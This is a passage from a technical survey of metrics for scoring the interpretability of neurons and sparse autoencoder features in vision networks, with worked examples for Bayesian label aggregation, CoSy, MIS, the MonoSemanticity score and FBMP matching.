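With $\eta = 0.23$, each yes multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.77/0.23 = 3.35, and each no divides them by the same number. If two of three workers say yes, one yes cancels the no. Under the study's flat prior of $\beta = 0.05$, the odds are then 0.053 × 3.35 = 0.18, so the entry in the concept vector is 0.15, whereas a majority vote would make it 1. Three yeses give 0.66. The prior can also come from SigLIP, and if that prior is 0.60, the same two-to-one vote gives 0.83.

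Any value of the flat prior between 0.02 and 0.2 worked well. Assuming one error rate for all images is a simplification, but allowing a different rate for each image gave slightly worse results. Better raters would probably help more. Agreement among workers in the main study, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.27 on ResNet-50 names and 0.19 on names for a vision transformer. Three of the study's authors reached 0.77 on a set of test images.

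Oikarinen and colleagues report that guided sampling reduces the number of images needed about 13-fold and Bayesian aggregation reduces the ratings needed per image about 3-fold, which together cut the cost about 40-fold. With 180 images and three workers per image, one name costs $2.16. The full study of 1,000 names cost $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 using uniform sampling and majority votes. A validation test suggests that a correlation estimated on this budget is typically off by about 20% of its value with the SigLIP prior, or 25% with a flat prior.

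The 1,000 names came from applying five methods to 100 units in each of two ImageNet networks. Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts but had to use only one here. Like Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, the method from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, choose names from a list. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) and MAIA use language models to write free-form descriptions, and MAIA first runs experiments on the unit. The table gives the average correlations.

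| Method | ResNet-50, flat prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Vision transformer, flat prior | Vision transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is because it is the only one of the five methods that tries to fit the whole range of activations. DnD and MAIA focus on the strongest activations, which tends to make their descriptions too specific.

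The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain, because it used SigLIP to choose its names and a SigLIP prior may therefore favour it. With the flat prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect falls to 0.024 on ResNet-50 (p = 0.06) and 0.008 on the vision transformer (p = 0.43), and the second gap could easily be chance. None of the averages is high, although a few individual vision-transformer units scored above 0.5, including one that responds to Alpine ibex and mountain goats.

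### Labels from a vision-language model

SigLIP can also supply all the labels without workers. The approach comes from language-model research, in which a model reads an explanation and predicts the unit's activations. In the NeuronEval paper, Oikarinen and colleagues treat those predictions as pseudo-labels for the concept. For images, SigLIP embeds the picture and the concept's name and measures their similarity. Embedding the ImageNet validation set takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU, and the same image embeddings can be reused for every name. Some concept bottleneck models also train on labels of this kind.

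*Beyond Top Activations* found that scoring with SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than the human study. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 100 worker judgements per name combined with a SigLIP prior, or 800 with a flat prior. The paper therefore recommends SigLIP alone for budgets below 100 judgements per name, human judgements with a SigLIP prior for 100 to 1,000, and human judgements with a flat prior above that. At $0.004 per judgement, these limits are $0.40 and $4 per name.

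SigLIP detects some concepts much better than others, which the average doesn't show. Oikarinen and colleagues grouped 2,048 ResNet-50 units by how well SigLIP detected their concepts. SigLIP's AUC was above 0.99 for 1,059 units but below 0.6 for 217, or about one in ten. A low match score for a name in the second group may mean only that SigLIP doesn't recognise the concept. An evaluator can check this by testing SigLIP on a few hand-labelled images. Specialised images may need a specialised model. Bouanani and colleagues, for example, switched to WhyLesion-CLIP for photographs of skin lesions.

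Using the same model to choose names and to score them is risky, because the model's mistakes then count as successes. The automated comparison gives some idea of the size of this effect because it included two versions of Linear Explanations, one that chose names with SigLIP, the scoring model, and one that used existing labels. On ResNet-50, the SigLIP version had the highest correlation (0.241), while the version using existing labels reached 0.179, slightly below CLIP-Dissect (0.190) and INVERT (0.187). On the vision transformer, the two versions ranked first and second (0.297 and 0.270), so the method's advantage there cannot come only from sharing a model with the evaluation. The advantage on ResNet-50 might, although the SigLIP version may also have had better candidate names.

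Evaluators must also decide how to turn similarities into labels. Bouanani and colleagues apply a sigmoid function to the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so their labels lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The sigmoid has little effect on a Pearson correlation, but the labels are not calibrated probabilities. Applying NeuronEval's rule of rounding at 0.5 would mark a concept as present in every image with a positive cosine.

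### Images generated from the name

CoSy, the framework by Kopf and colleagues, avoids labelling existing images by making new ones. It starts by giving the unit's name to a text-to-image model, which draws a set of pictures, typically 50. The evaluator then runs these pictures and a control set of natural photographs through the network and averages each activation map into one number. This gives a set $A_1$ of activations on the generated pictures and a set $A_0$ on the controls. CoSy compares the two sets using inverse AUC, which Kopf and colleagues simply call AUC, and a normalised version of MAD:

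$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar A_1-\bar A_0}{s_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the standard deviation of the control activations. Suppose a unit's activations are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on four control photographs and 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 on three generated pictures. The generated picture wins in 11 of the 12 pairs, so AUC is 0.92. The means differ by 0.6 and $s_0$ is 0.216, so MAD is 2.8. Dividing by $s_0$ makes MAD comparable between units.

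Unlike the formula in the previous section, CoSy's AUC gives no credit for ties, which are common with SAE features because they are usually zero. A feature that is zero on every control and active on 60% of the generated pictures scores 0.60. Counting ties as half gives 0.80, so a report should state how it counted ties.

Generated images have to resemble real examples of the concept. Kopf and colleagues generated images of 50 ImageNet classes using two generators and five prompts, then measured their similarity to natural images in CLIP's embedding space. Stable Diffusion XL with the most detailed prompt produced the images most similar to natural ones. Close-up prompts suited object classifiers, while plainer "photo of" prompts suited scene classifiers. Output neurons responded slightly more to generated images of their class than to natural ones, but true class names still scored far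 higher than random names.

The control set causes a less visible problem because nobody labels it. CoSy treats every control photograph as if it lacked the concept. If 40% of the controls contain an animal, a perfect "animal" unit that responds equally to generated and photographed animals has an AUC of only 0.80, counting ties as half. A broad name can therefore get a lower score even when it is correct. A name that is too narrow can still score well. Pictures of dogs would give the pets neuron from earlier a high score for "dog", since no one checks what else activates it.

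Kopf and colleagues used CoSy in 2024 to compare MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on the second-to-last layers of six networks. MILAN's AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, close to chance. Some of its labels, such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", are hard to depict, so its low scores partly reflect poor generated images. Kopf and colleagues respond that an explanation should be understandable. That is a fair criticism of "nothing" but less fair of "white areas", which plausibly describes what an early unit detects.

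INVERT had or tied for the highest AUC on five of the six networks. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that it has an advantage on this test because it chooses its names by maximising AUC. But CLIP-Dissect ranked first by MAD on all four convolutional networks.

A more recent method, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), also uses generated images to find names. The search starts from ImageNet class names. A language model proposes a name for a unit, SDXL generates five images of it, and the unit's mean activation on those images is the name's score. The language model uses the scores so far to propose another name, for ten rounds plus a final attempt at a summary. For one unit in a scene classifier, the best starting name was "pool table", with a score of 0.88, and the third round produced "weightlifting", with 1.46.

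This table compares the AUC scores from 2024 with those from Zaigrajew and colleagues on the four networks that both studies tested:

| Network | MILAN, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2024 | INVERT, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2026 | INVERT, 2026 | LINE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
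| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

LINE leads the 2026 versions of the older methods by 0.05 to 0.15, but leads the best 2024 results by at most 0.05 and ties them on the Places365 network. The studies sampled different units, so this comparison is rough. Still, differences in vocabulary probably explain part of the gap. Kopf and colleagues had added the dataset's class names to the candidate lists, and Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them. This limited CLIP-Dissect to 20,000 common English words, while LINE kept its ImageNet starting names.

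LINE also has a built-in advantage on CoSy. For a given unit, the mean and standard deviation of the control activations are fixed, so the name with the highest mean activation on generated pictures also has the highest MAD. LINE searches for that name using the same image generator as the benchmark. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to another generator, FLUX.1, its average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. Both still exceeded the older methods' scores, so the shared generator accounts for only a small part of the lead.

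Zaigrajew and colleagues also calculated the correlation between activations and SigLIP similarities on natural photographs, without using generated images. LINE again came first overall, with 0.047, but the methods' rankings often differed between the two tests. DnD had the lowest AUC overall (0.76, partly because of a software bug on vision transformers) but the second-highest correlation (0.041), and it beat LINE on both Places365 networks. Taking the best of LINE's starting names, without the search, gave an AUC of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.045. The search therefore improved AUC noticeably but barely changed how well the names fit the full range of activations.

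These correlations are also far lower than those in *Beyond Top Activations*, where CLIP-Dissect scores 0.190 on ResNet-50's pooled final channels, compared with 0.033 here. Both studies used SigLIP and ImageNet photographs, but they may have converted similarities to labels differently or used different candidate names. Correlations with SigLIP labels are not comparable across papers unless the whole procedure matches.

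Another test generates images from a candidate name and measures how reliably they activate the unit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the activation rate. For one ResNet-18 neuron, the name "curly dense coat" had a rate of 98% and "small round beards" only 26%, even though both names came from the neuron's most activating images. On ResNet-50, the average rate was 46% for MILAN, 51% for DnD, 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 86% for SIEVE, the paper's own method. But SIEVE uses this test to discard bad names, and it skips neurons without a clear peak in their activations. Its higher rate is therefore stronger evidence that the filter works than that its initial guesses are better.

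Drawing the concept tests whether the concept is enough to activate the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried the reverse, using an image editor to remove the named object from real photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activations of the units with those names to almost zero. However, the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or changed other parts of the picture, and a change in image resolution could lower activations by itself. Removing a different object from the same photograph would show how much of the drop comes from the editing itself.

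## Scoring whether a unit responds to one thing without naming it

All the scores so far require a name for the unit and labels for that name. An evaluator can test whether a unit responds to one thing without either, by measuring how similar the images that activate it are to each other. A unit that is active only on koalas passes this test even if nobody calls it "koala". *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed an early version, the Interpretability Index, which is the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most. Two later scores develop the idea. The Machine Interpretability Score automates an experiment with human participants, and the MonoSemanticity score weights every image by how strongly it activates the unit.

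### The two-choice task

Judy Borowski and colleagues designed the human experiment, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used to compare nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Between the two sets are two new images, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly, and the participant has to pick the strong one.

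If the unit responds to striped bellies, the nine positive examples all show birds with striped bellies, and the choice is easy. If the examples have nothing visible in common, the participant can only guess. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5.

The 2023 study collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units, with 30 people judging each unit. With real photographs as examples, all nine networks scored about 80%, and the newest ones did no better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. This was the easiest version of the task because the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose less extreme images, the scores fell sharply.

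### Replacing the participant with a similarity model

The human study cost at least $12,000 and covered only a small sample of each network's units. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model fine-tuned to match people's judgements of which images look alike. They call the result the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). The calculation for one unit has five steps:

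1. Record the unit's activation on every image in the ImageNet training set, averaging over locations if the unit is a channel.
2. Take the 200 most activating and the 200 least activating images. In each group, the 180 most extreme serve as examples and the other 20 as test images.
3. Build 20 tasks, each with nine positive examples $E^+$, nine negative examples $E^-$, a strongly activating test image $q^+$ and a weakly activating one $q^-$.
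4. For each test image $q$ and each set of examples $E$, compute $s(q, E)$, the average DreamSim similarity between $q$ and the nine images in $E$.
5. Turn the similarities into the probability of a correct choice, and average it over the 20 tasks.

The last step uses these formulas:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-),$$

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{0.16}\right), \qquad \text{MIS} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i.$$

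Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function. Each $\Delta$ measures how much more a test image resembles the positive examples than the negative ones.

The paper instead prints the constant as a multiplier, $\alpha = 0.16$, but that is incompatible with its own results. DreamSim similarities are cosines, so $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ cannot exceed 4, and multiplying by 0.16 would cap every score at $\sigma(0.64) = 0.65$. The paper reports groups of units that average 0.99. Dividing by 0.16, which is the same as multiplying by 6.25, makes scores that high possible. Anyone reimplementing the score can check it against GoogLeNet's layer mixed4b_3x3, for which Zimmermann and colleagues report an average of 0.912.

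Suppose that in one task for the striped-belly unit, $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the positive examples and 0.30 to the negative ones, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.40. Then $\Delta_+ = 0.30$, $\Delta_- = -0.05$, and $p = \sigma(0.35/0.16) = 0.90$. Multiplying by 0.16 instead of dividing would give 0.51, barely above chance. The choice is correct in either case, but a wider margin also raises the MIS.

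Zimmermann and colleagues fitted the constant on 5% of the units that people had already rated, so that machine and human scores would cover a similar range. They also tried two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, which ranked whole networks much as DreamSim did but matched human scores for individual units less closely. They left out units whose activation was practically constant over the training set. Such units are rare in most networks but make up more than 5% of the total in 22 of the 835 networks surveyed.

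An SAE feature that is zero on nearly every image has no meaningful "least activating" images for the second step, because hundreds of thousands are tied at zero. Drawing the negative examples at random from these ties avoids an accidental pattern, such as 200 consecutive files from the same class.

### What the survey of 835 networks found

Scoring a whole network takes less than an hour on a GPU on average, so Zimmermann and colleagues were able to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest.

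The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, so most of the difference between networks came from the worst units. In the networks with the widest spread, the scores formed two groups, one of them only slightly above 0.5. A network with an average score of 0.82 can therefore have either mediocre units throughout or a mix of clear and unintelligible ones, and a histogram is needed to tell which.

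More accurate networks tended to score lower. The paper's figure gives the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average MIS as −0.54 (Pearson) or −0.59 (Spearman, which compares ranks), while its text gives −0.50 and −0.55. The 2023 human study found no such relationship for real photographs, but it compared only nine networks.

The correlation of −0.54 is moderate, with accuracy accounting for about 29% of the variation in the average scores. It does not show that accuracy itself lowers the score, because accurate networks also differ from others in architecture and training data. Many of the 835 networks are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

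A training experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues suggests one possible explanation. They trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, and scored it after each one. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depended on colour. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch, then declined as accuracy rose. They hypothesise that the network first learns to detect simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces these detectors with more complex ones. If they are right, the score may fall even though each unit still responds to one thing, because that thing varies more in appearance from photograph to photograph.

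Scores also varied with the depth and width of the layer. They started high in the earliest layers, dipped within the first fifth of the network, then rose steadily before dropping again in the last tenth. Wider layers scored higher, with a Pearson correlation of 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only five points, each an average over many layers. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected width to matter, since a wider layer has more room to give each feature its own unit, but they caution that the correlation may reflect another factor, such as depth.

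### The MonoSemanticity score

MIS looks only at the two ends of a unit's activation range. In 2025, Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that uses every image in a collection and needs no negative examples. An image encoder, usually the self-supervised network DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$. The evaluator rescales the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With $\tilde a_n$ as the rescaled activation on image $n$, the MonoSemanticity score (MS) is

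$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

This is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations. For example, three images in a collection might have rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, while all the others have 0 and so don't affect the average.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
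|---|---|---|---|
| Images 1 and 2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| Images 1 and 3 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Images 2 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Total | 0.98 | | 0.748 |

The score is 0.748/0.98 = 0.76, whereas a plain average of the three similarities would be 0.40. The third image looks nothing like the others but barely activates the unit, so it lowers the score only slightly.

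The formula in Pach and colleagues' 2025 preprint divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give 0.25 for these three images alone, and almost zero with the rest of the collection included. But the preprint reports scores as high as 1.00 for rarely active features. Only the published formula can produce such scores, so it is the one to implement.

### SAE features against raw neurons

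Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers of CLIP and compared their features with the layers' own neurons. Their main table reports scores of 0.01 for raw neurons and up to 1.00 for SAE features, but it lists only the best unit in each set. The averages, in the appendix, are much lower. The table below gives the best and average scores for CLIP's final layer, using each of two encoders as the judge. The SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a nested dictionary whose first few features must reconstruct the activations on their own.

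| Units scored | Best, DINOv2 | Average, DINOv2 | Best, CLIP ViT-B | Average, CLIP ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| SAE, as many features as neurons | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| SAE, 4 times as many | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| SAE, 64 times as many | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The largest SAE has the best feature but the lowest average of the three. Its best feature scores highest partly because of selection, since the best of 49,152 features will usually beat the best of 768 even if both sets are equally good overall. A feature can also score about 1.00 when it is active on just two images, if they are near-duplicates. An evaluator should therefore report the average and the spread, along with the number of images on which each feature is active.

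The averages still favour SAEs, and with equal numbers of units about 90% of the SAE features score higher than the raw neurons. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how the score treats units that are always at least slightly active. When DINOv2 is used to compare images, the raw neurons in the final layer average 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002, and the averages for the other layers are the same. This value is probably roughly the similarity of any two photographs in the collection, since hundreds of neurons are unlikely to be so uniformly unselective.

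A neuron can score low even when the images that activate it most are similar to each other. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on 100 photographs of koalas and 0.4 on the remaining 49,900 photographs. Each pair of koala photographs has a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.0135. The koala pairs carry so little of the total weight that the score is still 0.0135. If the neuron had an activation of 0 on the other photographs, it would score 0.9. The low score correctly reflects that the neuron is active on every photograph, but it doesn't show whether the neuron's strongest images belong together.

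A fairer comparison would first set all but the strongest activations of each raw neuron to zero, so that the neuron is active on as many images as a typical SAE feature, and then compute MS. The neurons might still score lower than SAE features, since Pach and colleagues show one whose top images mix unrelated objects.

The benefit of SAEs is smaller when measured by MIS, which uses only extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues saw no strong advantage for SAEs on the GoogLeNet layer that already averaged 0.912. On a less interpretable ResNet-50 layer, the average rose from 0.854 to as much as 0.922 with ten times as many units. Both networks are convolutional, whereas Pach and colleagues studied CLIP's vision transformer, so architecture may also explain some of the difference.

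MS also depends on the SAE's sparsity setting. In one series, the preprint reports an average MS of 0.07 with about 50 features active per image and 0.37 with only one. Over the same range, the share of the variation in CLIP's activations that the SAE could reconstruct fell from 74.9% to 31.3%. Reports of average MS should therefore include a reconstruction figure, because an SAE can score higher by discarding most of what the network computes.

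### What resemblance between images leaves open

Consider a unit that is active on phones and rulers in equal numbers. Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.9 if both show phones or both show rulers, and 0.1 otherwise. About half the pairs match, so MS is about 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a unit that responds only to phones. MIS separates the two units far less. For the mixed unit, a test image of a phone has an average similarity of about 0.5 to the positive examples and 0.1 to the negative ones, while $q^-$ has a similarity of 0.1 to both sets, so $p = \sigma(0.4/0.16) = 0.92$. For the phone-only unit, $p$ is 0.99. A unit with two meanings can score well because the two-choice task tests only whether a strongly activating image can be told from a weakly activating one.

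A different weakness of MS is that it gives the same score of 0.5 to the phone-and-ruler unit and to a unit for a single broad concept whose images all have a moderate similarity of 0.5. "Striped" might be such a concept, since zebras, shirts and woodpeckers have little else in common. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore measures "clarity", which is how easily a common theme emerges from a unit's example images, separately from "polysemanticity", which is whether those images contain several distinct meanings. Someone with only MS can cluster the unit's most activating images to see whether they form separate groups or one loose group.

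Pach and colleagues' preprint contains some evidence that breadth lowers the score. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist photographs of species. Its first three features averaged an MS of 0.06, and its last and largest group of features averaged 0.24. The top images for the last group also tended to come from narrower branches of the tree of life. The early features may also be active on more images, which would lower their scores for the reason given above. Either way, a low MS is weak evidence that a feature responds to unrelated things.

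A high score can leave it unclear which property a unit responds to. If the striped-belly unit is active only on photographs of one striped species among reeds, the images closely resemble each other, but the unit could be responding to the belly, the species or the reeds. A high-scoring unit may also miss most examples of what it detects. A unit that is active on ten koala photographs and inactive on a thousand other koala photographs can score as well as one that is active on all of them, because neither MIS nor MS accounts for images that should have activated the unit but didn't.

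#### Weak activations

An MIS calculation uses 400 images, about 0.03% of the ImageNet training set. Oikarinen and Weng found that the most strongly activating images account for only a small part of most channels' effect, so a high MIS leaves most of a unit's behaviour untested. The method also allows less extreme test images, and Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their survey with images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

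MS combines weak and strong activations in a single score. Two images with activations of 0.1 form a pair with a weight of only 0.01, but weak activations can still dominate the score if there are enough of them. For example, if a unit has an activation of 1 on each of 100 snow scenes and 0.3 on each of 1,000 dog images, the pairs of dog images have about nine times the total weight of the pairs of snow scenes.

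Computing the score separately for several activation ranges would be more informative. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) does something similar for language models by asking a judge to find the one text that does not activate a feature. Accuracy depended on which tenth of the feature's activation range the examples came from, although it stayed above 75% in the lower tenths for the most interpretable features.

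#### The encoder that judges similarity

Changing the encoder from DINOv2 to CLIP ViT-B raises the average MS of the same raw neurons from 0.01 to 0.48, so scores from different encoders are not directly comparable. Most of this shift comes from the similarity that each encoder assigns to unrelated photographs, and an evaluator can remove it by computing

$$\text{MS}' = \frac{\text{MS} - m}{1 - m},$$

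where $m$ is the average similarity of random pairs. Using the raw-neuron averages as estimates of $m$, the three SAEs in the table score 0.15, 0.22 and 0.12 with DINOv2 and 0.21, 0.27 and 0.11 with CLIP. The two judges now give similar values and rank the three SAEs in the same order.

Rescaling cannot correct for features the encoder represents poorly. If the encoder groups birds by species and is not very sensitive to plumage patterns, a unit that perfectly detects striped bellies across fifty species will look inconsistent. Judging CLIP features with a smaller CLIP is also risky because the two networks may group images in the same way. Agreement between unrelated encoders is better evidence, as is agreement with people. A later section examines agreement with people, along with the scores of untrained SAEs.

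Scores that are quick to compute are also easier to optimise for. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that developers could build networks that score well on MIS but make decisions that remain hard for people to understand, and that mistaking such a network for a transparent one could be a safety risk.

### Newer tests

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies MIS to four vision networks, language models and biological neurons, using 100 reference items and 10 queries. The original MIS used 20 tasks with nine positive and nine negative examples, so papers need to report their settings alongside the score. *Complete or Sparse* expands the abbreviation as "Mechanistic Interpretability Score", but the metric is the same.

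*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) replaces the two-choice task with an odd-one-out task, which measures how consistent a unit's most activating images are. DreamSim or LPIPS again takes the place of the human participant. A second version, cross-odd-one-out, measures the diversity of a set of units as a proxy for how many distinct concepts they cover.

The diversity measure can detect redundancy that an average MIS or MS would miss. An SAE with a thousand copies of one excellent koala feature would have a very high average on either metric. Pach and colleagues check for such duplicates in their preprint by comparing the 16 most activating images of every pair of features. Among about 75 million pairs in one SAE, only 20 had an IoU above 0.5. The single-unit test in AutoPsych still relies on the most activating images, so it does not solve the problem of weak activations.

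Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, returned to human participants with a harder task. Participants see a visualisation of an SAE feature and maps of the important image regions, then predict where the feature will be active in a new image. This tests whether they have understood which part of the picture matters, which neither MIS nor MS measures. Across a range of vision transformers, features from self-supervised and foundation models were consistently harder to predict than those from supervised models.

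## Scoring sparse autoencoder features against annotated concepts and edited images

When a dataset has concept labels, an evaluator can compare every SAE feature with every concept, using the match scores described earlier. This is harder for SAEs than for ordinary neurons because an SAE may spread one concept over several features, none of which matches it well alone. A large dictionary also contains so many features that some will match a concept by chance.

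SAE training can cause a feature to miss part of its concept. Suppose an SAE has a feature for striped bellies with direction $w_1$, and another for a woodpecker species that always has a striped belly, with direction $w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The network represents the woodpecker as $w_1 + w_2$ and other striped-bellied birds as $w_1$. The SAE could activate both features at 1 for the woodpecker, for a total activation of 2. It could instead change the woodpecker feature's direction to $w_1 + w_2$ and leave the striped-belly feature at zero, for a total of 1. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but a penalty on total activation favours the second. The striped-belly feature then misses all of these woodpeckers, which lowers its F1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls this effect absorption and presents a general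 version of the result by Chanin and colleagues.

### Why reconstruction and sparsity are not enough

Many studies evaluate vision SAEs only by how accurately they reconstruct activations and how few features they use. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each vector and some active much more often than others. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and the correct sparsity on these vectors.

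All four types of SAE had an explained variance of 0.71, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. The TopK SAE, which keeps the $K$ largest activations for each input, recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered 7–9%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common ones, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most rare concepts.

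For real images, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared reconstruction and sparsity with an autointerpretability score borrowed from language-model research. They divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and caption every cell. A language model reads the captions and activations from five images that strongly activate a feature, and guesses the concept. It then predicts the feature's activations on ten other images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. These are the results for three SAEs trained on DINOv2 activations from CUB:

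| SAE type | Share of features active | Reconstruction ($R^2$) | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, with a penalty on total activation | 50% | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| MP, which selects features one at a time | 0.8% | 0.99 | 0.35 |

The vanilla and MP SAEs had the same autointerpretability score, although one used about 60 times as many features as the other. The TopK SAE reconstructed almost as well as both, but its score was less than half of theirs. Across all 27 combinations of SAE type, image encoder and dataset, $R^2$ was between 0.89 and 0.99, while the autointerpretability score never exceeded 0.43. Neither reconstruction nor sparsity correlated strongly with the autointerpretability score.

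In autointerpretability scoring, the language model receives only captions, so a feature for a subtle texture may score low because the captions leave it out. In a user study with 16 people and two features, the model's scores for 14 images correlated with people's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

### Matching groups of features to a concept

Klotz and colleagues instead compare features with human annotations. They count a feature as active on an image if its activation is above zero. In one-to-one matching, they assign each concept the feature with the highest F1. As in Yan and colleagues' work, a false positive (FP) is an image that activates the feature but lacks the concept, and precision is the share of activating images that show the concept.

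To allow for concepts that an SAE has split, Klotz and colleagues propose Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which builds a small coalition of features for each concept. It selects features using a weighted version of F1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + FP + \beta^2\,FN}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary F1. Their default of $\beta = 0.5$ gives more weight to precision, because a feature that covers only part of a concept is acceptable if other features can cover the rest. The procedure has four steps:

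1. Start with an empty coalition and a list of all the images that show the concept. This list is the residual.
2. Find the feature with the highest $F_\beta$ against the residual.
3. Add it to the coalition, which counts as active whenever at least one of its features is active (a logical OR). If this does not raise the coalition's F1 against the full set of labels, discard the feature and stop.
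4. Remove the images that activate the new feature from the residual. Return to step 2 until the coalition has $k$ features.

Suppose there are ten photographs, the first six of which show a striped belly, and an SAE with four features:

| Feature | Active on photographs | F1 alone | $F_{0.5}$, first round | $F_{0.5}$, second round | $F_{0.5}$, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
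| B | 4, 5, 7 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 1 to 9 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| D | 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

One-to-one matching chooses C, with an F1 of 0.80. FBMP first chooses A, which leaves photographs 4, 5 and 6 in the residual. It then adds B, which raises the coalition's F1 from 0.67 to 0.83 and leaves only photograph 6. D fits that photograph best, but adding D would make the coalition active on all ten photographs and lower its F1 to 0.75, so FBMP stops with A and B.

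With $\beta = 1$, it would have chosen C first and stopped, because C covers the whole concept and leaves nothing in the residual. Klotz and colleagues see the same pattern in real data. With $\beta = 1$, the score is high after one feature but soon stops improving, while lower values of $\beta$ need more features but reach a higher final score.

Klotz and colleagues print a formula for the final score that combines features with a logical AND. In the example, features A and B are never active on the same photograph, so AND would give an F1 of zero. The algorithm and the formula for edited images below both use OR, so OR is the version to implement.

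OR works well when an SAE has split a concept into varieties, such as striped bellies on sparrows and on woodpeckers. It does not work for the earlier example of one feature for stripes and another for the belly region, because "stripes or belly" describes most birds. Identifying a striped belly requires both features at once, and FBMP can't combine features that way, so an evaluator who suspects this kind of split should also test pairs of features joined with AND.

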